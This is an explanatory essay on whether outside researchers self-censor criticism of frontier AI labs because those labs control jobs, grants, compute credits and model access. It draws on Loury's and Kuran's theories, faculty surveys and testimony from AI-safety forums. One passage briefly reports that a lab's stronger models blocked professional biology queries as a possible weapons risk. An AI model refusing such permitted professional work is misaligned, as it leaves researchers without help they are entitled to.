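# Self-censorship by academics and job seekers who depend on frontier AI labs

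## What outside researchers depend on AI labs for

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Journalists and regulators watch how these companies behave, but outside researchers do much of the technical scrutiny, and many of them also want something the labs control. Self-censorship here means that someone withholds or softens a criticism they believe because they expect making it to hurt them.

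A hypothetical doctoral student in machine learning, a year from finishing, tests a public model and works out that the lab behind it cannot have run one of its safety tests the way it told the public. The student hopes to work at that lab, uses free credits from it to run experiments, and has a supervisor who is waiting to hear from it about a grant. The student can publish the finding, write to the lab privately, put a milder version in an appendix, or say nothing. Real researchers have each of these ties to AI labs.

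The outsiders are students and other job seekers, established academics, independent researchers, and third-party evaluators. Independent researchers work without a university post, often from one short grant to the next. Third-party evaluators are organisations that test a lab's models or check its safety claims. Lab employees are relevant here only where a company's treatment of them affects people outside the company.

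Outside researchers depend on AI labs for jobs, grants, compute credits (free or discounted use of a lab's models or computers) and access to the models themselves. A lab can grant or withhold any of these.

### Jobs

A lab's own managers decide whom to hire, and they don't have to explain a rejection. They can turn down a candidate before making an offer, without having to withdraw anything, and the candidate rarely learns why.

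Most new AI PhDs take jobs in industry. The share rose from about 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020, and Stanford University's AI Index put it at roughly 71% for 2022. Industry includes banks, chip makers and start-ups as well as frontier labs, so these figures are only an upper limit on the share who join the labs.

Industry's pull is strongest on people early in their careers. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, a March 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security that first ran in Nature, cites a model built on nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This comparison combines differences in career stage and citations, so the gap between early-career researchers and veterans who both have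 average citations must be a good deal smaller.

Pay partly explains why researchers leave universities for industry. Meta, which recruits from the same pool as the labs, reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, far more than a new graduate can expect. According to Schneier and Sanders, companies that let researchers publish can hire them at salaries roughly 20% below those for comparable jobs where publishing is forbidden. Researchers evidently value open publication, though many still leave universities.

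A graduate can work at a university, a government institute, a nonprofit or a smaller company instead of a frontier lab, and someone who has fallen out with one lab can apply to its rivals. But only a few employers train frontier models, and anyone who wants to do that work has to please one of them.

### Grants

Grants are the largest sums on offer, and they mostly go to institutions. In June 2026 Anthropic pledged $200 million to an Economic Futures Research Fund. Fortune (2026) found few details at the launch beyond a plan to fund research trials and evaluations of public policies the company considers promising. Anthropic published the details on 22 July in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, and the fund will make no direct grants below $1 million. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits with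 experience of large field experiments may apply, but individuals may not apply in their own name. Anthropic had made small grants under an earlier programme and found it too hard to manage many at once.

The fund has five priorities: AI's effect on workers inside firms, retraining, income support, worker stakes in AI-driven growth, and public investment. Many of the interventions to be tested come from Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework. Some, such as taxes on corporate profits, computing and automation, are against the company's financial interest. The conduct of AI labs is not among the five priorities, although Anthropic also welcomes ambitious proposals on other topics. In its agenda, Anthropic asks for partners willing to share their findings publicly at key milestones. The agenda does not guarantee that grantees can publish whatever they find, nor does it give Anthropic a right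 to approve what they publish. The application details are in a separate request for proposals.

OpenAI's closest equivalent in size is a set of medical research grants from its affiliated nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in first grants to nonprofits and universities for open scientific datasets. Governments also take lab money. Anthropic's *Partnerships* lists a commitment of $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a United States federal programme to speed up science with AI.

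A lab would find it awkward to take back a signed grant, but it alone decides whether to offer another. Researchers can also seek funding from public science agencies and private foundations. Public funding in the United States has become less dependable, and Schneier and Sanders describe universities that have faced "massive losses of federal funding" and threats of investigation.

### Compute credits

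Universities have fallen furthest behind in computing. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI in 2025 and were expected, when Schneier and Sanders wrote, to spend $650 billion in 2026. Much of this money builds data centres that serve customers as well as train models, so these totals are not the cost of a single model, but no university budget comes near them. CITRIS's *Is Silicon Valley pricing academics out of AI research?*, a short item from a University of California research centre, concludes that academics must often work with technology companies to get adequate support.

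Credits fill a small part of the gap. They let a researcher run a lab's finished models, which is enough for many experiments but not for training a frontier model.

Anthropic's main scheme, AI for Science, began in May 2025 and gives researchers free use of Claude, its family of models. *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (Anthropic, 28 October 2026) names 20 foundations, institutions and research groups as partners in an expansion and reports hundreds of supported projects, from biology to mathematics. In August, Anthropic announced that a project can now receive up to $50,000 in credits. An older Anthropic help page gives a limit of $20,000 over six months. Reviewers assess proposals for scientific merit, likely impact and technical feasibility, and screen them for biological dangers.

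The official rules, which Anthropic last updated on 25 August 2026, leave nearly every decision with the company. It chooses the recipients "in its sole discretion" and may cancel, change or suspend the programme, and applicants agree in advance to bring no claim if it does. Recipients must take part in surveys and interviews, and must let the company use their names and photographs in advertising worldwide, permanently and without payment. The rules include no right for Anthropic to approve or delay a publication, which gives recipients some protection because the rules are, by their own terms, the entire agreement on the subject. They also include no guarantee that a researcher's credits will be unaffected by a critical result.

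A second Anthropic offer gives subscriptions to whole research groups. Under the *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), the first 10,000 scientists to pass verification get a year of standard seats free or premium seats at $15 a month, with up to 25 seats per group. The head of the group must work at an accredited university or nonprofit institute, in the natural sciences, mathematics, computing, engineering or a related field. Recipients have more security than holders of science credits. Anthropic may close the offer at any time, but groups already on it keep their price for the rest of the year unless they lose eligibility or stop using Claude for 90 days.

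People who study model safety get much less. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, the program gives successful applicants $1,000 in credits, a fiftieth of the ceiling for a science project, and gives more only in rare cases. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month and reserves the right to reject any of them for any reason. It doesn't explain its decisions, and applicants who hear nothing after the monthly review have been rejected.

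OpenAI's Researcher Access Program similarly offers up to $1,000 in non-renewable credits, which expire after 12 months, for research on the responsible use of AI, its risks and its effects on society. The *Researcher Access Program application* lists topics including fairness, misuse and economic effects, so the company subsidises some research likely to find faults in its products.

The larger programme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, is for people who use AI in their research. OpenAI launched it on 29 July 2026 as part of a $250 million science initiative, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) valued a place in the first offer at roughly a year of the company's $200-a-month plan, and each winner could invite four colleagues. OpenAI received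 more than 13,000 applications in the first wave and chose to fill the first 10,000 seats by lottery among eligible applicants, according to an August update to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026).

In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced that the programme's target had risen to 200,000 researchers, with 50,000 new grants available on a first-come, first-served basis. Each new grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators, but on the cheaper Plus plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* confirms that earlier winners keep their original terms. With a lottery or a queue, nobody at the company chooses among eligible applicants, which matters for critics. Anthropic's science credits and the two $1,000 programmes all depend on somebody's judgement of the proposal.

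In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes papers that use its API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model) and lists weaknesses, safety problems and bias as subjects it wants outsiders to examine. According to a 2024 copy on ToS;DR, a site that collects companies' terms, researchers may give OpenAI advance notice of a paper but don't have to. The policy goes further in inviting scrutiny than anything in Anthropic's science rules, but it does not bind OpenAI to keep funding the researchers who respond.

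Google has supported academics for longer than either rival. It has funded doctoral fellowships and faculty awards for years, and it has lent researchers its AI chips for free through its TPU Research Cloud.

Some credits go to whole universities, in which case individual researchers don't apply for them or sign anything. Nichols (2026), in *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*, reported one such commitment of Claude credits to leading universities and AI institutes. Staff at the Australian National University are building coursework that relies on an AUD $500,000 donation from Anthropic, including a first-year course with a large enrolment. A department in that position would have to rewrite its teaching if the credits stopped.

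Researchers can run small projects without credits from a lab, because anyone in a supported country can open an account and pay for access. Many research budgets can cover $1,000, though perhaps not a student's. Large experiments are harder to run without credits, since few academic grants allow for $50,000 of model use.

### Model access

Even researchers with funding depend on a lab to decide who may use its models and for what. Nearly anyone may use a released model under the lab's usage policy, which also binds researchers whose use the lab subsidises. The policy conflicts with red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to make a model misbehave and so send requests the policy forbids. Anthropic's credit programme grants no exemptions, and the company acts against accounts that break the policy too often. A researcher who works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that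 employee to seek an exemption, and people who specialise in breaking a model's safeguards can apply to a separate bounty scheme. OpenAI also holds safety researchers to its policies, and invites those who think a suspension was a mistake to appeal.

Labs restrict some fields more than others. In August 2026 Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists on its science programmes to its Opus models, because its stronger Fable models blocked professional biology queries as a possible weapons risk. It was setting up separate access to its Mythos models for life scientists, in partnership with the US government.

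Unreleased models are much harder to access. Anthropic reserves them for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", which outsiders cannot join through the credit programme. It lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, among the organisations that have tested its models. It has also begun to bring evaluators inside the company, starting with the consultancy Accenture. The lab decides who gets this access, and it can end the arrangement without cancelling anything by not sharing the next model.

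Open models are a partial substitute for access to the labs' own models. Swiss public institutions built one called Apertus, which Schneier and Sanders present as an alternative to corporate AI because its makers released the model, its training data and the development process. Its makers did not design it to compete with the frontier labs. Researchers can learn a great deal about language models in general from Apertus, and nobody can withdraw a copy they have downloaded. But it cannot show whether a particular lab's unreleased model is dangerous or whether that lab described its tests honestly, so researchers still need the lab's permission to investigate those questions.

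Few outsiders depend on a lab in all four ways. The usual pattern looks like this:

| Group | Jobs | Grants | Compute credits | Model access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students and other job seekers | The main dependence | Indirect, through a supervisor | Common, in small amounts | Released models |
| Academics who study AI | A possible next employer, for them and their students | Through their university | Common | Released models; seldom unreleased ones |
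| Academics in other fields | Rare | Large sums for some economists and life scientists | The main dependence | Released models, with limits in biology and chemistry |
| Independent researchers | Often a hoped-for employer | Rarely direct, since large funds want institutions | Usually up to $1,000 | Released models; red-teamers risk suspension |
| Third-party evaluators | Staff may move to a lab | Varies | Varies | The main dependence, above all for unreleased models |

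## What counts as self-censorship and what only looks like it

A person censors themselves about a lab when they believe a criticism of it, would voice it if they expected no harm, and withhold or soften it because they do expect harm. This is still self-censorship if nobody has threatened them or if they are wrong about what would happen.

An onlooker can't directly see why someone stays silent. An academic who has never criticised OpenAI may fear the company, think well of it, or work in an unrelated field.

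Researchers who study free speech use a similar definition. *Silence in the Classroom* (Honeycutt, 2024), a survey of American academics for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, defined self-censorship for respondents as refraining from sharing views for fear of social, professional, legal or violent consequences. This definition leaves open whether the person would have spoken without that fear. People keep most of their opinions to themselves for lack of time or interest, so not writing a blog post about a lab is usually not self-censorship.

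### Silence with other causes

If a doctoral student works out that a lab can't have run a safety test the way it told the public, and the finding is never published, fear is one possible reason.

The student may have signed a contract that limits what they can say, such as one that gives a lab the right to request redactions. Such a restriction stops even people who would gladly speak and aren't afraid, and it matters most for evaluators who test unreleased models. It can overlap with self-censorship, because a nervous signer may read a vague clause more broadly than the lab's lawyers would. Whatever the signer holds back beyond the clause is self-censorship. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes both in research on social media. Platforms typically impose a contractual restriction by making researchers accept a data use agreement before they get data through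 an official interface. Some of the same researchers also scrape public posts with automated tools, and the paper suggests that they may be less willing to publish scraped findings for fear of losing the official access. That reluctance would be self-censorship. The paper argues that this fear is plausible but doesn't measure how common it is.

Or the student may have checked again and decided that the lab was right. In that case, the student sincerely agrees and has no criticism to withhold.

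Selection changes what a group says even when no member changes their views or how they express them. If the three harshest critics at a ten-person institute leave for other work, the institute's reports will become less critical of the labs even though the other seven write as before. Hiring only people who admire the labs has the same effect.

In an agenda shift, researchers change what they study to fit the money or access they can get. Anthropic offers far more credits for science projects than for safety research, so a student might reasonably choose to work on proteins, never test the model and never find the fault. Pressure can also lead researchers to avoid a topic. Ithaka S+R's *Monitoring State and Federal Policy Impacts on Research Practices*, an April 2026 survey of 4,003 researchers in the United States, found that 20% had avoided certain topics because of state laws and policies,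 rising to 29% in states with laws on "divisive concepts" or similar measures. Fear may well have influenced these researchers, but someone who never does a study has no result to hide, so the public loses research rather than a criticism that somebody already believes.

Ordinary confidentiality protects someone other than the speaker. A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards may keep it quiet because publishing it would help people misuse the model, but that reason applies only until the lab fixes the flaw.

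Moderation is the hardest to separate from fear. A researcher might cut an angry paragraph because a calm one will persuade more readers, or because they want the lab to keep listening. Burgess (2025), in *U.S. Academics Have Freer Speech Than We Think*, counts the wish to be civil, or to stick to one's own expertise, among the more benign kinds of self-censorship. *Self-Censorship and Associational Life in the Liberal Academy* also traces some academic self-censorship to civility and finds both good and bad effects on debate. By the three conditions above, these people aren't censoring themselves unless they also fear that speaking plainly will hurt them. In practice they often do, since a lab that stops listening to a researcher may also stop giving them credits. It helps to ask whether they would use the same words about a company that could do nothing for them. Someone who writes gently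 about the lab they hope to join, and harshly about the same fault elsewhere, probably isn't just being polite.

Self-censorship isn't always wrong. *Self censorship for democrats* calls it an "ordinary vice" of democratic societies and defends tolerating it on democratic grounds. That defense is easier to accept for an opinion that thousands of people share than for a safety-test flaw that only a few people know about.

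### Two hard cases

A researcher who is sceptical of a lab may spend six months on a joint project with its staff and then stop criticising it. If she has changed her mind, she isn't censoring herself, because she no longer has a criticism to withhold. This is true even if she changed it for a poor reason, such as liking her new colleagues, rather than a good one, such as seeing careful work that the lab never publishes, though a change made for a poor reason does weaken outside scrutiny.

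Self-censorship can turn into sincere agreement, because holding one view while voicing another is unpleasant and giving up the view ends the discomfort. A researcher who censors herself in March could sincerely agree with the lab by September. What she says in private is the best clue. If she still criticizes the lab to old friends, she is censoring herself in public, but if she defends it to them too, she has probably changed her mind.

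Suppose a researcher finds a fault and tells the lab privately instead of publishing. Whether this is self-censorship depends on her motive. It isn't if she is giving the lab time to close a security hole, or if she thinks its engineers will fix the problem faster without a public dispute. But if she would have published had she not applied for a job there, she is censoring herself in public, even if she was frank with the lab.

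When a researcher raises a concern privately and the lab ignores her, her next step is good evidence of her motive. She now has a reason to publish if she kept it private because she thought that would work. But if she did so because it was safe, publishing is as risky as before, and she is likely to drop the matter.

### Weighing benefit against risk

In a simple model, a person speaks if B > p × L. B is the benefit of speaking as the speaker values it, including any good the criticism might do, credit for the finding, and the relief of saying what one thinks. L is the loss if a penalty comes, and p is the chance that it does. Both p and L are the speaker's own estimates, so a mistaken belief that labs punish critics affects behavior in the same way as a correct one.

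In the Stanford lecture *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, the economist Glenn Loury (2026) describes much the same choice in words. He says it depends on the chance of persuading the audience, which is part of B, and the damage to the speaker's reputation, which is L. When people expect not to persuade anyone, even a modest risk is enough to keep them quiet.

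Suppose the doctoral student applies to three labs and has an independent 30% chance (an invented figure) of an offer from each. The chance that all three reject the student is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, so the chance of at least one offer is 65.7%. If the lab that the student criticised rules the student out, the chance of an offer falls to 51%. If all three labs rule the student out, it falls to zero.

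If the student values having at least one offer at 100 points, losing one lab means a loss of 14.7 points and losing all three means a loss of 65.7. If the student sees a 20% chance that publishing will bring a penalty, the expected loss, p × L, is about 2.9 points when only the criticised lab would react and about 13.1 when the others would follow. A student who values speaking at 5 points would publish in the first case and stay silent in the second. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether students think a reputation for making trouble spreads between labs.

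Real offers aren't independent, because a strong candidate tends to impress every lab. If the three labs always agreed about candidates, the student would have a 30% chance of at least one offer with or without the criticised lab. But if the student wants to work only at the criticised lab, losing it cuts their chance of an offer they want from 30% to zero.

The same arithmetic also explains why people soften criticism instead of withholding it. Suppose all three labs would react, but a mild version in an appendix brings half the benefit at a tenth of the risk. The student gains 2.5 points against an expected loss of about 1.3, so the appendix is a better choice than either silence or a plain statement, even though few people will read the criticism there.

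Burgess argues that academics often overestimate the risks of speaking and underestimate the rewards, because universities favour original and risky work in the long run. Burgess examined 80 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which FIRE recorded a firing, resignation, demotion or suspension after a controversy over a scholar's speech. Burgess counted 48 scholars who lost a job or a job offer, and only 16 of them had tenure or were on track for it. For comparison, the United States has about half a million full-time faculty.

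Those numbers are reassuring for a tenured professor, but less so for a student who wants to join a lab. A dismissed professor can go to the press or to court, and the case enters a database, but a lab that passes over an applicant leaves no such record. Burgess's count also can't include people who kept quiet because they expected to be punished, so it could be low either because speaking is safe or because the threat of punishment works well.

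Burgess also explains why B tends to be small. The speaker bears the risk alone, while the benefits of honest research go to everyone, so each academic has a reason to let somebody else speak. Their silence then makes speaking riskier, because a lone critic looks more extreme than one of twenty.

### How whole groups go quiet

The public learns of a fault if even one person who knows about it speaks, so the fault can come out even if many of them are timid. If five people know and each independently has a 20% chance of speaking, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.8^5, or about 33%. With fifty people, it is about 0.001%.

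By this reasoning, the faults most likely to stay hidden are those that only a few people know about. These include faults in unreleased models, which few outsiders test.

The calculation for fifty people depends on their deciding separately. People who rely on the same lab don't. They worry about the same lost access, they hear the same rumours, and one cold email to a colleague can put off the whole office. Suppose that half the time something has frightened everyone in the group and nobody speaks, while the rest of the time each member speaks with probability 0.4. On average each person still speaks 20% of the time, but the chance of total silence is very different:

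| People who know | Each decides independently | All share the same fear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 54% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 50% |

When witnesses share the same fear, adding forty-five more hardly helps. The split between frightened and calm periods is invented, and a weaker shared fear would have less effect. But even if members spoke 2% of the time in frightened periods and 38% in calm ones, all fifty would still stay silent about 18% of the time. Adding witnesses who depend on the same lab therefore helps much less than adding a few who don't.

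### Fear that outlasts punishment

People may expect a lab to punish critics even if it never has. Theories by the economists Loury and Timur Kuran help explain how such a belief can survive.

Loury, in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), argues that when someone's remark offends a group, its members ask what sort of person would say it. Loury assumes that the group routinely shuns anyone who speaks offensively, and that the people most faithful to its values are mostly also those who most want to stay in good standing. A listener who knows nothing else about the speaker should then conclude that the speaker is probably not faithful, since a faithful member would have had more to lose. Faithful members foresee this and keep quiet. Only people who don't care about the group still make such remarks, which makes the listeners' suspicion more accurate.

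Loury's examples include American university presidents in the 1980s who doubted that selling shares in companies active in South Africa would help black South Africans. The apartheid government was the most visible source of the argument that economic sanctions would hurt black South Africans. A president who resisted selling the shares would look like an obstacle to racial justice, and Loury writes that most of the doubters found this unpalatable. The example is an illustration rather than a test, because Loury has no data on what the presidents privately thought.

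The same logic applies to hiring. Suppose only people who want a lab shut down publicly accuse it of misreporting its tests. A manager who reads the same accusation from an applicant may reasonably guess that the applicant would be unhappy there and choose someone else. The applicant loses the job even though the manager wasn't seeking revenge. Later applicants learn to leave out such accusations, which makes the manager's guess more accurate.

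Once everybody complies, the group has nobody left to punish. Newcomers see no punishments, but they also see nobody speaking out, so they can't tell what would happen if they did. Loury's argument starts from actual punishment and explains how fear can outlast the penalties that caused it. The claim that rumour alone could start the process goes beyond his argument.

The 2026 lecture stresses that nobody has to coordinate any of this. People hear few dissenters, take the quiet for agreement and become more cautious themselves. Loury lists signs of the pattern, such as moral preambles before factual claims and appeals to "complexity" where a writer could have named a cause. Each sign is weak evidence on its own, because people also call a question complex when they sincerely think it is.

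Preference falsification, the subject of Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, goes further than keeping quiet. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the book's definition, in which people falsify a preference by choosing to convey a public preference that differs from their private one, the one they would express without social pressure. A student who doubts a lab's safety tests and says nothing is self-censoring, while a student who has the same doubts but praises the tests at a recruiting dinner is also falsifying a preference.

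In Kuran's theory, people respond to the pressure they perceive, some or all of which can be imaginary. They also differ in how many others must speak out before they will. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, that there is "safety in numbers", but that the first critic can't know whether there will be a second.

Suppose five researchers all privately think a lab misreported a test. One will speak regardless, the next will speak once one person has, the next once two have, and so on, so all five end up speaking. If the boldest were slightly more cautious and also waited for somebody else to go first, nobody would speak. The five would have the same opinion of the lab as before, and the lab would have done nothing to any of them. Since no critic would come forward, nobody would find out how the lab would have reacted, and the belief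 that it retaliates would persist without any retaliation.

Kuran developed the theory largely to explain why revolutions surprise people, and the dissidents he had in mind risked prison or death. An AI researcher risks much less, but probably also feels less need to speak. Kuran holds that people dislike misrepresenting themselves, so one bold critic may be enough to end this kind of silence. If the silence lasts, though, newcomers learn the field from what its members say in public. They may never hear the objection, in which case their agreement with the lab is sincere.

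### The missing survey

As of December 2026, no known survey asks outside researchers whether they hold back criticism of frontier AI labs. This is a serious gap because both theories predict that researchers who do so will seem content.

The closest attempt is a call for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people in AI safety. In *Research request prestige tax quantifying epistemic silence*, the Institute for Classical Dialogue asks junior staff at AI safety and evaluation organisations to take a four-minute survey on whether they hold back. Some of those organisations, such as METR, are outside the labs. But the survey is about silence towards senior colleagues, not towards labs, and no results appear to be public.

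The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed people who study technology companies from outside. According to the announcement of its report, 85% named funding as their most significant challenge, 60% faced barriers to accessing data, and nearly 70% reported safety or security threats (CITR, 2025). These figures describe the pressure on researchers but don't show how many gave in to it. Some of the pressure came from political actors rather than companies.

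Eric Welch and Timothy Johnson asked academics a question close to the one needed here, but about the federal government rather than AI labs. Their article, republished by Techdirt as *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, reports on a survey of 280 scientists at 131 American universities about steps they had taken since January 2025 out of concern for their work or careers. Almost half had reframed research topics, 43% had warned students or collaborators to be careful in public, and more than a third had abandoned plans for at least one topic. The survey shows that academics will admit to this kind of caution when asked. However, it mixes self-censorship with agenda shift, and the federal government, which funds much of the country's science, has more power over academics than any one lab.

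General surveys of faculty give a rough baseline. In Honeycutt's 2024 survey of 6,269 academics at 55 institutions, 35% said they had recently toned down their writing for fear of controversy. When researchers asked social scientists the same question at the end of the McCarthy era in the 1950s, 9% said they had. Only 5.57% of the people Honeycutt invited took part, and those with a grievance about free speech may have been more likely to answer. Respondents most often raised diversity policies and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The 35% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many academics hold back criticism of AI labs, but it does suggest that a fair amount of caution is normal in universities whatever the labs do.

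In the same survey, 85% said their administration never pressures them to avoid controversial research. Academics can evidently be cautious without orders from administrators, as Loury and Kuran would expect, though students and colleagues can make life unpleasant for them too. Academics without tenure were more likely to censor themselves in every professional setting Honeycutt asked about, which fits the formula, since they have more to lose.

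Direct evidence of self-censorship about the labs would have to show that the same person believed a criticism, was willing to publish it, and held back out of fear. A survey could ask whether respondents had held a specific criticism of a lab in the past year, whether they had wanted to publish it, and what stopped them. Frightened people may not trust a promise of anonymity, and one professor told Honeycutt they had waited two weeks before daring to fill in the form. A list experiment avoids this problem. Half the respondents see a list of harmless statements, and the other half see the same list plus "I have held back criticism of an AI lab to protect my career". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them, and the difference between the two averages gives the share who have held back. A list experiment can also provide evidence that people are not hiding their views. When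 political scientists used one to study Vladimir Putin's popularity in Russia, they found little sign that people were faking their approval.

Researchers could also compare what the same person wrote before and after a tie to a lab began or ended, or compare private drafts with the published versions. OpenAI's lottery for places in its academic programme could serve as an experiment. If the winners went on to publish less criticism of OpenAI than equally eligible losers, the free subscriptions would be the likely cause. The comparison wouldn't show whether the winners were afraid, felt grateful or had changed research topic, and it would have to use work from before November, when OpenAI opened new grants that the losers could claim.

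## People who hope to be hired by a lab

Job seekers have more reason than most outsiders to avoid criticising a lab, because it can turn them down without explaining why. The argument that they do keep quiet has three steps: a few labs offer the jobs that many AI researchers want most, applicants believe that a lab will notice public criticism and count it against them, and they therefore withhold it. Any of these steps could be wrong. Applicants may have good options elsewhere, think labs ignore or even like criticism, or expect a penalty and publish anyway.

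### How much people want the jobs

Money is one reason people want to work at a lab. According to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, published by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, earnings for the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million, in 2015 dollars. Top academic salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

People who work on AI safety often have another reason to want a lab job. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a guide for people weighing such jobs, emphasizes access to the newest models and to computing. Some safety work, such as checking whether a model's safeguards hold up against a specific threat, benefits enormously from both. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe may see a lab job as their best chance to prevent one. For that person, rejection is a large loss (L in the earlier formula)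 even if they care little about pay, and they can tell themselves that staying quiet serves safety.

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a small group of researchers who can get extraordinary pay and choose among companies, and reports that labs struggle to keep them. A lab that rejected one of these researchers over a critical blog post might lose them to a rival, but a student applying for a first job doesn't have that bargaining power.

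Axios also describes frontier AI as a tightly connected ecosystem, in which companies invest in one another and hire from the same small pool. In the earlier example of three applications, the student's decision depended largely on whether a reputation for making trouble spreads between labs. It may, because staff who change companies take their opinions of other researchers with them. But a manager may not mind criticism of a competitor.

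Some people who could join a lab decide against it. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay in the law and security publication Lawfare, Chandar and Frazier (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving universities, including their own, Stanford and the University of Texas. They say AI expertise is gathering in a "Silicon Tower" and warn that society risks losing the expertise to govern what the labs build.

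Chandar and Frazier worry about who will understand the technology. Lab staff use models that are months ahead of the public ones. According to OpenAI figures they cite, the company's median researcher has AI agents that do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. Scholars who stay outside the labs don't see this firsthand, but those who have ruled out working for a lab no longer have a job there to lose, although they may still want its data or credits. The departures Chandar and Frazier describe are mainly selection rather than self-censorship.

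### Whether labs hold criticism against applicants

A lab can easily find out what an applicant has written about it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field in which young safety researchers train, find funding and publish largely outside universities and journals. Much of their work is on public websites, where a hiring manager can read it in a few minutes.

It is hard to tell whether hiring managers reject applicants for criticizing a lab. No lab has announced such a policy, and a lab that had one would have little reason to write it down. In a 2024 online discussion among people in AI safety, one participant argued that employers prize "good judgment" but have no agreed test for it, so applicants can't know whether strong disagreement with a lab's plans will look like poor judgment. The participant also thought that groups openly critical of the labs had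 gained a reputation for being unserious or untrustworthy, and that some doubts about these groups were genuine but people in the field had exaggerated them.

The creator of AI Lab Watch, a website that scored the labs on safety, replied that their own experience had been different. Senior people in AI safety had been overwhelmingly positive about the site, although its creator admitted that people who disliked it might not have said so. The first participant suggested that the site was well received because the scores didn't really threaten the labs, criticising labs had become less taboo over the previous year, and people accept a detailed scorecard more readily than an attack on a lab's whole approach to safety.

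Neither of them had any data on hiring. But if the last explanation is right, applicants can still criticize labs in ways that labs tolerate, and the public will hear plenty of that criticism but little of the more damaging kind.

### What people in the field say about themselves

First-hand testimony is scarce. The participant who worried about "good judgment" also wrote that many people entering AI safety hope to work at a lab one day, and rightly expect that being known as a critic would keep them from being hired. On this account, only people who have given up on working at a lab criticise labs strongly.

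That claim is about other people, and the participant's own experience was milder. The participant found it easier to evaluate and criticise labs after spending more time with people in London and Washington, who had fewer ties to the labs than people in the San Francisco Bay Area. The participant didn't describe a withheld criticism or a penalty, and allowed that someone who started in London might have changed in the opposite direction after moving to California. This sounds more like colleagues influencing what a person believes than like fear.

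AI Lab Watch's creator agreed that people often avoid criticising labs in public because they fear harm to themselves, their organisation or people connected with them. This, too, is a report of other people's fears. A reader commenting on a Transformer article complained more broadly that researchers who can't fund themselves have few ways to be truly independent of companies, universities and funders' preferences. The comment describes dependence, but it doesn't show that anyone kept quiet because of it.

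In early 2023, a software developer who had recently moved to Berkeley wrote about repeatedly hearing that people in effective altruism, a movement with close links to AI safety, were reluctant to voice criticism. Most were afraid of annoying an important funder. This surprised the developer, who didn't share the reluctance. In the same post, the developer objected to inviting AI hardware companies to the movement's career fairs.

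The developer argued that people overestimate both the chance of losing support and the size of the loss, much as Burgess argues about academics. The developer also argued, on moral grounds, that people should accept the penalty even if it is real, because a funder that punishes accurate criticism will get away with it unless others can see both the criticism and the refusal of support.

That works better for grants than for jobs, because people may notice when a funder drops a project it has supported for years. The developer was also unusually well protected, because a mid-career engineer who had worked at ordinary software companies could go back to them if every employer in AI safety said no. The post acknowledged that many others didn't have that option.

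One reply came from a writer who had also thought that people exaggerated the risk, and had attributed their fear to social anxiety. The writer had published a critique of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and later applied to an organisation committed to that view. The organisation rejected the application straight away, explaining that the writer wasn't convinced of longtermism. The writer bore no grudge and was glad to get a reason, but decided that the people who feared losing opportunities were more right than they had seemed.

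This case is an example of what Loury's reasoning suggests about hiring. The applicant lost an opportunity over an open disagreement, although nobody wanted revenge. But the employer wasn't a lab, and the applicant hadn't self-censored, since they had published the critique.

None of these people identifies a criticism of a lab that they withheld to protect a job application. Anyone who had withheld one would have good reason not to mention it, particularly if they were still applying. But second-hand reports are weak evidence in a small community, because ten people who have each heard that colleagues are afraid may all have heard it from the same two colleagues.

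### The dispute over career advice

People in AI safety have argued for years about whether to work at a lab. Much of the argument concerns 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good and lists lab vacancies on its job board. One critic of the labs wrote privately to its staff to object that the board presented jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to help with the world's most pressing problems, without warning applicants about the companies' conduct. Some of the jobs, such as IT support, had little to do with safety.

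The critic asked for a reply within two weeks and said they would otherwise go public. The nonprofit removed one engineering vacancy. Nine months after writing the letter, the critic published it and complained that little else had changed. By the test of motive in the previous section, fear wasn't the critic's reason for keeping the matter private.

Defenders of lab jobs replied that safety researchers inside a company can see what it is doing, influence colleagues who build the models, and blow the whistle if it behaves recklessly. The critic agreed that whistleblowing would justify the jobs if employees actually did it, but doubted that they would. Other opponents of lab work argue that a company of a thousand people will change an idealistic recruit rather than the other way around.

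Advice to work at a lab also affects people who never get a job there. If advisers steer the people who worry most about AI towards the labs, many of the most motivated potential critics become applicants, and criticism of the labs could hurt their chances of being hired for as long as they keep applying.

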